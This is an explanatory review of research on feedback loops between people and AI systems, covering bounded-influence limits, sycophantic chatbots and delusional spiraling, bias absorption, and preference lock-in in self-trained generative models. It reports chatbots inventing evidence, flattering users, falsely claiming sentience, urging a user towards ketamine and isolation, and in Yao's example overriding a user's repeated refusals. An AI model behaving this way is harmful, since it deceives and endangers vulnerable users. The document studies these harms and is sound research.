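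*Later endorsement* instead depends on whether the person approves of the outcome afterwards. Kanwal and Tran turn this into a limit on regret. At the end of a chosen period, the person should not strongly prefer another course that was readily available. This would allow a strict teacher whose pupils complain at first and are grateful later. But like a delayed rating, the test fails if the system has changed what the person wants. An assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health could leave her eating badly and content with what it had done.

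*Informed consent* depends on how the change came about. Diana may have hired a trainer because she knew she would resist exercise when tired, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran point to accounts of consent in bioethics, which separate autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. Consent seems to explain the difference between Bob and Diana better than their initial or later preferences do. But it doesn't settle Alice's case, because she consented to refusals and then withdrew her consent. It also works better for a definite plan, such as a course of therapy, than for thousands of small recommendations whose combined effect nobody can describe in advance.

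Kanwal and Tran also propose a rule for the "informed" part, which is that a system should not increase the factual errors on which someone's preferences rest. This would forbid converting Bob with false theories and allow nudges that give Diana accurate information. The rule does not cover changes that involve no false belief, such as a growing taste for gossip, and applying it requires reliable evidence about what is true.

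### Limits on the size and speed of influence

Instead of judging each change, a regulator or designer could limit how much a system may change anyone. Kanwal and Tran call this *bounded influence*. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, E for the average over the ways things might turn out, and d for a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if it meets two limits:

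sum of Δ(t) over the whole period ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

Suppose a woman's interest in chess would rise by 0.01 a week under the baseline but rises by 0.03 a week with a video app. The gap after t weeks is 0.02t. The weekly gaps add up to 0.9 after nine weeks and 1.1 after ten. If the limit B on this total is 1, the app exceeds it in the tenth week, when that week's gap is only 0.2.

The sum therefore depends on how long a difference lasts as well as how large it is. If the app stopped promoting chess but the woman kept her new interest, the gap would still add to the sum every week. Over a long enough period, any lasting change would push the sum over the budget, even a welcome one.

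Kanwal and Tran present δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the distance between two paths at one moment. A jump of 0.2 in a day and a gradual rise of 0.2 over ten weeks reach the same value. Limiting speed would require capping how much the distance can grow from one step to the next.

Comparing averages can also miss influence. A news feed might turn undecided people into strong supporters of a policy (1) or strong opponents (−1) with equal probability, while the baseline leaves them at 0. The average is 0 in both cases, so Δ is also 0, even though the feed has polarised everyone. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of influence compares the whole range of possible preference paths and would detect this, but it gives only a yes or no, so it treats a trivial effect like a large one. A measure of distance between the two full distributions would detect the change and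 also show its size.

Whether a system exceeds the limit also depends on the baseline. The 2022 recommender study used random recommendations, while Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. A lively AI tutor might far exceed the limit when compared with no teaching but stay well within it when compared with a good teacher. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and both limits open and report no experiments, so their proposal is an untested framework for setting limits.

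### The harm of freezing preferences

Limiting a system's influence on its users can protect them from manipulation, but it can also prevent them from developing new preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player. The player initially enjoys only delivering finished dishes but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the way to the onions, even when using them would improve the team's score, because handling them would change those preferences.

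Outside games, the preferences a system preserves may already be harmful. A therapy chatbot that served a man's initial preferences would support the unhealthy patterns of thought he had come to escape. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Leaving such preferences alone is also a choice about what someone will want later, and preferences that develop without intervention aren't necessarily the person's own.

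The same problem can affect a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values change between generations and when conditions change abruptly, while personalised assistants optimise for the preferences they currently infer. If millions of people got advice fitted to their present views, they might encounter fewer of the arguments that usually change norms.

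Krueger and colleagues answer part of this objection by distinguishing between removing a system's incentive to change preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. A news service with no incentive to change preferences would gain nothing by making readers more predictable, but it could still show them a good argument and let them change their minds. A service with an incentive to preserve preferences would have a reason to withhold the argument.

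The work of tutors and therapists is to change people, so removing the incentive to do so is not enough. Someone also has to decide which changes count as help. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the demands on a system should grow with its influence, so a tool with slight and temporary effects would need few safeguards, while a personal assistant that someone uses every day for years would need much stronger ones.

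## How conversations with a chatbot reinforce beliefs

A chatbot can strengthen a user's beliefs within one conversation, without any retraining. Suppose a woman tells a sycophantic chatbot that she has doubts about the flu vaccine. It mentions a report of a severe allergic reaction, or makes one up. She becomes more doubtful and says so in her next message, and the chatbot responds with more support for her doubts.

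In some reported cases, long conversations with a chatbot have left people dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs. Researchers call this delusional spiraling. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that even someone who reasons perfectly can spiral.

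### A perfect reasoner and a sycophantic chatbot

In the model, a user wants to know which of two opposite claims is true, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. She starts at 50% for each. The available facts, such as news headlines, favour the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she gives a claim a 70% probability, she asserts it 70% of the time and the opposite 30% of the time.
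2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts.
3. It replies with one statement. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it is invented.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the correct formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that every reply is impartial.

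An impartial reply is 1.5 times as likely to favour a claim if the claim is true as if it is false (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each confirming reply therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each opposing reply divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, one confirmation raises her confidence to 60%, and five raise it to 88%. If confirmations outnumber contradictions by twelve, her odds are multiplied by 1.5¹², or about 130, and her confidence passes 99%.

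The chatbot in this model has no plan to convince her of anything, and if she wavers, it supports both sides in turn. The loop arises because she more often states the opinion she already leans towards. Let p be her belief in the false claim and q the share of sycophantic replies. The chance that the next reply supports the false claim is:

qp + 0.4(1 − q)

The first term covers sycophantic replies, which repeat her opinion, and the second covers impartial replies, which mislead her 40% of the time. Her belief in the false claim tends to grow when the total exceeds one half, which happens when p is above 0.4 + 0.1/q. If half the replies are sycophantic, this threshold is 60%, and two misleading replies at the start are enough to take her past it.

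Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with a fully sycophantic one. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. The table gives the rates for conversations of unlimited length, calculated from the same equations. The rates within 100 rounds are lower, mainly at low levels of sycophancy.

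| Share of sycophantic replies | Tipping point for belief in the false claim | Users who eventually become 99% sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0.8% |
| 10% | None | 3% |
| 20% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 52.5% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made random statements instead of sycophantic ones, to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of error. At every share of such replies above zero, fewer users became certain of the false claim than with the sycophantic chatbot. According to the equations, 9% of users eventually become certain if half the replies are random, compared with 31% if half are sycophantic. Random errors are as likely to contradict a false belief as to support it, whereas sycophantic ones support it more often as the belief grows.

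### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues found that restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced false certainty but did not eliminate it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. A fact picked at random supports the false claim 40% of the time, but when the user states that claim, the chance that at least one of the chatbot's two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. By the same kind of calculation as in the table, a truthful chatbot that always picks the most agreeable fact eventually makes about 15% of users certain of the false claim, instead of 50%.

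If the chatbot had ten facts to choose from, its chance of finding a suitable one would be over 99%, so the restriction would make little difference. Real chatbots can draw on far more than two facts about most subjects.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She starts by treating every degree of sycophancy as equally likely and revises her estimate based on the replies. This knowledge greatly reduced false certainty at every level of sycophancy. However, when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels it fell again, because the user soon noticed that the chatbot was just agreeing with her. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to recognise and gives enough honest replies to remain credible.

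Surprisingly, combining the two remedies worked less well than only warning users. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that could invent evidence, probably because sycophancy is harder to notice when a chatbot selects facts than when it invents them.

Mathematically, a warned user who starts out 50% sure and has a correct picture of the chatbot can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she considered possible. The much higher rates in the table therefore depend on users wrongly trusting the chatbot to be impartial. Even so, Chandra and colleagues point out that a small increase in risk affects many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

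The model greatly simplifies its user, who has no other source of information, treats every reply as new evidence and has no feelings about the answer. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* adds a liking for flattery, which could reinforce the user's beliefs further. However, most real users also talk to other people, who may disagree with them.

### What people absorb from a biased machine

Experiments show that people can adopt a machine's errors through repeated exposure, even if the machine does not flatter them. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this with 1,401 participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

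Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On new sets, the network answered "sad" 65% of the time.

The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the faces barely predict a person's answer, the best guess is the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with two artificial sets of answers, each 53% "sad". A network trained on almost entirely correct answers reproduced the three-percentage-point bias without amplifying it, while one trained on random answers output "sad" every time.

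Another 50 people then judged new sets of faces. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their first answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before the trials with the AI, 50.7% in the first block of those trials and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's, so they had learned its bias rather than just copied its answers.

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the AI. These people studied the first group's answers but did not amplify the bias significantly, and participants who then saw these people's answers did not become more biased. To test whether the answers or the label "AI" made the difference, the researchers also told some participants that the AI was a person, and others that the human answers came from an AI.

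| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "sad" answers (percentage points) | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | A person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | A person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

Both the AI's stronger bias and the label contributed to what people learned. The label had the larger effect on whether they immediately changed an answer.

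Working with an accurate AI improved people's judgement. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, working with several programs in turn. After they worked with a program that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6 at the start. After they worked with an accurate program, their average error was 13.5 points, down from 15.0. In longer tests with a single program, both effects grew with practice. The average bias reached 5.0 points with the biased program, and the average error fell by 3.6 points with the accurate one.

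Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found that both had influenced them equally. Someone whom a biased program makes more biased may not notice the change.

The effect also appeared with a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After people saw these pictures, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. That share did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

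These experiments show each half of a loop but not a complete one, because nobody retrained the AI on the answers of the people it had influenced. Glickman and Sharot also did not test how long the effects last. People absorbed only about a tenth to a fifth of the dot program's bias. A sycophantic chatbot may be more persuasive than that program because it supports what the user already suspects, or less so because its errors follow no fixed pattern that a user could learn.

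### Bidirectional belief amplification

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains how a person and a chatbot might strengthen the same false belief, a process the paper calls *bidirectional belief amplification*. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion.

Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him. He tells a sycophantic chatbot, which treats the suspicion as reasonable. He gives the reply too much weight, partly because it confirms what he already believes and partly because it seems to come from a knowledgeable outsider. He then describes the next incident at work with more certainty. The chatbot's later replies draw on the whole conversation, so they build on both his suspicion and its own earlier agreement.

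A second loop can develop alongside the first. As the man comes to see the chatbot as a friend, he may confide in it more and see other people less. He then talks less with people who might doubt the plot, so he loses a balancing influence.

Dohnány and colleagues think people with some mental health conditions are at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who let each reply multiply the odds of a belief by 3 instead of 1.5 would need five net confirmations, rather than twelve, to become more than 99% confident in it. People with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them.

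To test the mechanism, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with one language model playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had told the simulated users how paranoid to be and given the chatbot one of six styles, some of which reinforced paranoia. The simulation is therefore limited evidence of how real people respond. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients at British mental health clinics, but the group calls many parts of its account speculative and does not know how common the process is.

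### The chats of people who became delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group, and all their chats contained signs of delusional thinking. There were 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a language model label them. In a sample, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

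More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as very important, for instance by comparing a remark to a multibillion-dollar invention. In 21.2%, they falsely presented themselves as sentient. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued about twice as long as after other messages. This could mean that romance kept people talking or that people who were already deeply involved were more likely to express romantic interest.

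Some of the histories show how a loop can begin and persist. One person started by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Another asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then kept refining the message and pasting it into new conversations, manually carrying the effects of each conversation into the next.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined how users and chatbots influenced each other in chats from 19 people recruited in the same way. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how much a message that did so raised the odds of another later, from the user or from the chatbot, and how quickly this effect faded.

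| Influence | Turns until half the influence of a message has faded | Average multiplier on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.5 | 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but this faded so fast that its average effect was the smallest of the four influences. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, which gave the user more delusional messages to respond to. Agreement with the user's latest message is therefore only part of the problem, and a chatbot also needs to be able to retract something it has already said.

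A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the chats significantly better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. This supports bidirectional amplification but does not prove it, because Mehta and colleagues could show only that delusional messages from one side helped predict later ones from the other. A worsening manic episode or a long session on one subject could produce the same pattern. An experiment could settle the question, but deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

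The labelling may also have exaggerated the influence. The language model that labelled each message also read the three messages before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. Human raters agreed with the model on only about two-thirds of the user messages it labelled as delusional.

Neither study can show how common such spirals are, because the researchers chose people who had already come to harm and did not compare them with people who held similar conversations and stayed well. Chandra and colleagues report that a support organisation, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 cases. Nobody knows what share of all cases this represents, or how many of these people would have become delusional anyway. Radio and television also featured in people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

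Researchers can test the chatbot's side more directly. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed behaviours typical of such spirals. But design makes a difference. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an earlier test with simulated users, in which GPT-5 pushed back more and was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the model behind most of the chats that Moore and colleagues analysed.

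### Drift in long conversations

A chatbot can also drift away from what its user wants without reinforcing any delusion. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, distinguishes between what a message literally says and what the chatbot infers from the history of the conversation. These inferences shape its replies, which become part of the history it draws further inferences from. Over time, the chatbot may rely more on its picture of the user and less on the user's latest message.

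Yao divides the process into three stages. At first the chatbot has little information about the user, who corrects it often. Then it becomes more useful, and the user trusts it, confides in it and corrects it less. In the last stage, corrections fail because the chatbot treats them as more evidence for what it already assumes. In Yao's example, an exhausted user keeps refusing to write a report for work. The chatbot, which has learned how much the job matters to the user, keeps offering easier ways to write the report. Finally it argues that the user is free to leave but is still talking.

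Drift can probably reverse during a conversation. Yao argues that it can slow down but not reverse, because the old text remains, but corrections remain too, and old text may lose its influence. In Mehta and colleagues' analysis, even the chatbot's influence on itself faded, although it could stay raised for about 17 of its messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test with technical conversations also showed that a long history does not always make a chatbot more compliant.

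Yao developed the framework from observation and has not tested it in controlled experiments. The framework's most testable claim is that corrections eventually stop working. Researchers could give a chatbot the same correction after 10, 100 and 1,000 messages and see whether it complies. They would need to vary the content of the conversation separately from its length, since the two have different effects.

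### Training users to notice

Users might also learn to recognise such changes in themselves. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, propose training people's metacognition, which means awareness and control of one's own thinking. They suggest simple habits for four moments:

- Before starting, decide whether the chatbot is to serve as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and how costly a mistake would be.
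- When a reply seems unusually convincing, ask for the strongest counterargument.
- After rephrasing the same question several times, stop or ask for other ways of looking at it.
- Before acting on the chatbot's advice, check an independent source, and wait if the stakes are high.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues leave tests of these habits to future work. Existing evidence suggests that awareness helps some people but is not enough for everyone. Warnings greatly reduced false certainty in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, but Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people recognised sycophancy and became more sceptical, while others considered it acceptable or even welcome.

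Habits that depend on noticing an influence may fail because people often miss it, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. A rule tied to a visible event, such as being about to cancel a vaccination appointment, should be easier to remember.

Checking an independent source also reduces the share of a user's evidence that is sycophantic. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user whose chatbot gives sycophantic replies half the time has a 31% risk of eventually becoming certain of something false. If she gets half her evidence from an impartial source instead, only a quarter of it is sycophantic and the risk falls to 13%, even if she never suspects the chatbot. This works only if she gives both sources equal weight. Yao suggests that people who rely heavily on one chatbot may dismiss a contradictory answer from elsewhere, then return to the familiar chatbot, which tells them they were right.

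## Loops that run through shared training data

A false belief that grows in one person's conversations with a chatbot mainly affects that person and the people around him. It can also affect strangers if his conversations, or the outputs he liked, are used to train the model's next version, because other people will use that version too.

People can help train a model without meaning to, as users of the image generator Midjourney do. A user types a description, gets four pictures and asks for a larger version of her favourite. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users chose to enlarge. Model outputs also enter training data when people post them online, and LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, already contains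 some. Chatbot companies can use conversations directly. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of six leading American developers in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. According to Stanford University (2025), all six fed users' input back into their models, and some offered no way to opt out.

### Selection by fixed preferences

Ferbach and colleagues first work out what repeated selection does if users' preferences never change. In each round, the model produces K candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The reward r(x) measures how much users like output x, and the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^r. If K is large, each round changes the share of x among the model's outputs to:

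new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all outputs)

If one kind of picture has a reward 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by 10.5% per round, reaching 148 times its initial value after 50 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, keeps rising towards the highest value available at the start. The model therefore comes to produce what users like best, although nobody has calculated a reward or used reinforcement learning.

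Selection reduces diversity. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of e^r, so it is largest when the outputs' rewards vary widely. Each round of selection tends to reduce that variation, and in the limit every remaining output has the highest reward.

Selection can also remove variety that nobody objected to. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs, then retrained it ten times on selected pictures of its own. When they selected for airplanes, the model collapsed to airplanes, as expected. In another run, they selected pictures that an image classifier could label confidently, whatever the subject. The proportions of the classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

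These results assume that everyone selects by the same standard. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) let one preference decide a share q of the selections and a different preference decide the rest. They prove that the model can then keep producing outputs that each preference favours, even without new human-made data. If the two preferences favour completely separate outputs, the first preference's favoured outputs end up as a share of exactly q of what the model produces.

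Some spillover is more realistic, since people who love detailed paintings may also like photographs. Suppose q is 30% and each side's selections boost the other side's favourites a tenth as strongly as its own. If the first side's long-run share settles, the limits derived by Falahati and colleagues put it between 22% and 33%. If q is smaller than the spillover from the first side's selections, that side is no longer guaranteed a share, and a minority's favourites may die out.

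### Preferences that follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop the assumption that preferences stay fixed. They represent each output x as a vector of features φ(x), such as its subject or style, scaled to length 1. A second vector, w, describes how much users value each feature. The reward, r(x) = w · φ(x), measures how well the two match. Each round has three steps.

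*Selection.* The model produces K candidates, and users pick candidate x with probability

e^(τr(x)) / (sum of e^(τr) over the K candidates)

The sharpness τ determines how reliably users pick the candidate they prefer. If τ is close to 0, they choose almost at random.

*Retraining.* The next model trains on a mixture of the picks and reference data, which comes from outside the loop:

new share of x = (1 − η) × share of x in the reference data + η × share of x among the picks

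Here η is the synthetic share, the fraction of the training data that the model itself produced.

*Preference update.* Users move towards the average features of what the new model produces:

new w = (1 − β) × old w + β × average φ of the new outputs

The adaptation rate β is 0 if preferences are fixed and 1 if people want exactly what they last saw.

The third step is the least certain. Studies of recommenders show that exposure can strengthen a taste, weaken it or leave it unchanged. But there is some evidence that a model's outputs can change people's moral standards. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations designed to make people judge norm violations more strictly or more leniently shifted their judgements for at least two weeks. The experiment doesn't show that people drift towards whatever a model produces most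 often.

### Two styles, twenty rounds

Suppose an image generator produces only paintings and photographs, in equal shares. The two have no features in common, so φ is (1, 0) for paintings and (0, 1) for photographs. Users value paintings slightly more, so the two numbers in w differ by 0.1. Their choice between two candidates has sharpness 1, β is 0.5, and all the training data is synthetic.

Both candidates are paintings a quarter of the time. Half the time one is a painting and the other a photograph, and users pick the painting with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or 52.5%. The new share of paintings is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.525, or 51.2%. Paintings now lead photographs by 2.5 percentage points in the output, so the new preference gap is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.025, or 0.0625. The table continues the calculation and compares the results with those for users whose gap stays at 0.1.

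| Round | Paintings, preferences move | Preference gap | Paintings, preferences fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.100 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 51.2% | 0.062 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 0.052 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 54.1% | 0.070 | 56.2% |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.18 | 62.3% |
| 15 | 75.3% | 0.44 | 68.0% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 0.81 | 73.2% |

At first, the shift in users' preferences slows the change in the model's output. The output is still nearly even, so seeing it makes users more indifferent. Once paintings' lead in the output exceeds users' preference for them, exposure strengthens that preference, which makes selection more one-sided. After twenty rounds, the model produces almost only paintings, and users have come to prefer them strongly. Someone who surveyed users only then would conclude that the model was giving people what they wanted.

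A small initial lead in the output, perhaps because one kind of picture was easier to collect, can outweigh users' small initial preference for another kind. If photographs begin with 53% of the output and everything else stays the same, the preference for paintings disappears within three rounds and photographs take over. If users' preferences were fixed, paintings would win from any starting share above zero.

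### Winner lock-in

Wei and colleagues prove that, with purely synthetic data, every item has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and users' preferences match its output exactly. Mixtures of equally liked items can also persist in principle, but in the example, any small advantage for either paintings or photographs upsets an even split between them.

They call convergence to a single item "winner lock-in" and prove that it happens if the item is already close enough to winning. With two candidates, sharpness 1 and features like those in the example, the proof requires the item to have over 95% of the output already and users' preferences to be near it. The takeover from 50% in the table follows from the equations but not from this theorem. An item also needs distinct features to lock in, because selection can't favor one of two items that look the same to users.

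Having several groups of users may protect variety less when preferences adapt than when they are fixed. If two groups see the same outputs and adapt at the same rate, each round of the preference update shrinks the difference between them by the fraction β. At β = 0.5, less than a thousandth of the difference remains after ten rounds, so the groups lose nearly all of the disagreement that preserved both kinds of output in Falahati and colleagues' model. Wei and colleagues leave open how several groups would behave.

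Training rounds can also happen much faster than people's preferences change. At one round every five hours, the pace of Cursor's coding model, twenty rounds would take about four days. Programmers' tastes would hardly change in that time, which corresponds to a β close to zero. When a developer retrains a model only every few months, users' preferences have more time to adapt to it.

### Mixing in reference data

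Reference data changes the outcome because it puts back some of what selection removes. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and its users always reach the same equilibrium, wherever they start, if:

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

L_p bounds how much a change in the model's outputs can affect the next round's selection, and L_w bounds the effect of a change in preferences on that selection. Both are worst-case bounds, so the condition is very strict. At sharpness 1, it requires a synthetic share below about 0.28%.

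The real threshold can be far higher. If the reference data for the two-style example is half paintings and half photographs, the preference gap at an equilibrium equals the lead of paintings in the output. Near an even split, selection enlarges this lead by about a quarter, and mixing multiplies it by η, the synthetic share. The lead can sustain itself only if 1.25η is above 1, which requires η to be above 80%.

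| Synthetic share | Long-run share of paintings, starting with a small preference for them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 80% or less | 50% |

Wei and colleagues tested their theory by retraining an image model on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds. In each round, the model produced 10,000 pictures, and a formula that simulated users' choices selected from them. When the training data was all synthetic and the simulated users initially valued only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When the users initially preferred cats, the model ended up producing mostly cats. When 90% of the training data came from the original photographs, all ten classes kept roughly equal shares under either initial preference. When half the data was synthetic, airplanes settled at around 50%.

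The small language model GPT-2 behaved similarly when Wei and colleagues retrained it on news articles. When there was a preference for sport and all the training data was synthetic, sport made up over 90% of the model's output by the tenth round. Adding reference data again stabilised the output. But GPT-2 didn't reproduce its training mixture accurately, and the topics in its output were unequal even when it was trained only on reference data.

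These experiments support the claims about selection and reference data more than the claims about changing preferences. The adaptation rate was 0.01, so preferences could move at most 18% of the way to the model's outputs in 20 rounds. Fixed preferences as one-sided as these would also have caused a collapse. At a rate of 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly because users first became less particular, as in the two-style example. The experiments included no real users. The stable runs are also a weak test of a unique equilibrium, because a model that gets 90% of its data from a balanced collection can change only a little.

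### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to beliefs. They propose that a feedback loop between chatbots and a whole population can make the population converge on false beliefs that later evidence hardly changes.

In one mathematical model, many people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making independent, imperfect measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. Each person mistakenly treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier belief, so she counts that belief twice. The AI then includes her inflated confidence in its next announcement, and everyone counts it again.

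Let a be the AI's trust in each person and h each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means treating the other's stated belief as equal to one's own. With n people, the condition for lock-in is:

n × a × h > 1

Above this threshold, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so random errors in the early measurements outweigh everything measured later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on the truth at or below the threshold and has no chance of doing so above it. As in the two-variable model of a user and a chatbot, the outcome depends on the product of the two influences.

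With 100 people, lock-in requires only that both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. This condition assumes that the AI's trust in each person doesn't shrink as the number of people grows, so it may overstate the risk for a chatbot with a billion users. If the AI gave each of n people a weight of 1/n, lock-in would require h to exceed 1, meaning that people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues make the related point that people tend to give each individual opinion less weight in a larger group.

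They also simulated the process with a language model, which played 100 people with different opinions on four controversial questions from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that summarised their opinions, and the simulated people were told to trust this authority to a set degree. In all four simulations, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Nobody received new evidence, though, and because one model played every part, some of the convergence may reflect the model's leanings.

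The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that several studies of user feedback also use. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged the concepts in a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts. Then they looked for sudden changes in the trend in diversity when the site switched to a new model version.

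At all three switches with enough data, the trend in diversity turned downward. A gradual change in the kind of people using the site would not normally cause such a break. Over the longer term, however, value-related concepts became less diverse in messages to GPT-4 but more diverse in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers controlled for user identity among the most active 1% of users, diversity fell on all six measures after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

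Even a real drop would not show that the loop caused it. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer human data. Users may bring it different tasks, or may have changed how they divide their work between the two models. The messages record what people brought to a chatbot, which may become narrower without any change in their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A company could test the explanation by randomly assigning users either a model retrained on recent conversations or an otherwise identical model trained without them.

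### Assistants and changing social norms

Personal assistants could slow down changes in a society's values even if they never share training data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a user whose values are V, an assistant whose picture of those values is M, and social conditions to which the values E would be best suited. In the simplest version:

change in V per step = α(M − V) + k(E − V)

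change in M per step = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her with strength α, experience pulls her towards E with strength k, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. That picture comes from her past, so it is always somewhat out of date.

If E changes at a steady pace, the user eventually trails it by (α + λ)/(λk) steps. With the paper's default values (α = λ = 0.1 and k = 0.05), she is 40 steps behind with the assistant and would be 20 steps behind without it. Raising α to 0.5 puts her 120 steps behind. Yet the assistant's model of her values is only 1/λ, or 10, steps behind them, however strongly it influences her. If she judges the assistant by how well it understands her, she has little reason to stop using it. The paper calls this a trust trap and adds that sycophancy would hide even the remaining mismatch.

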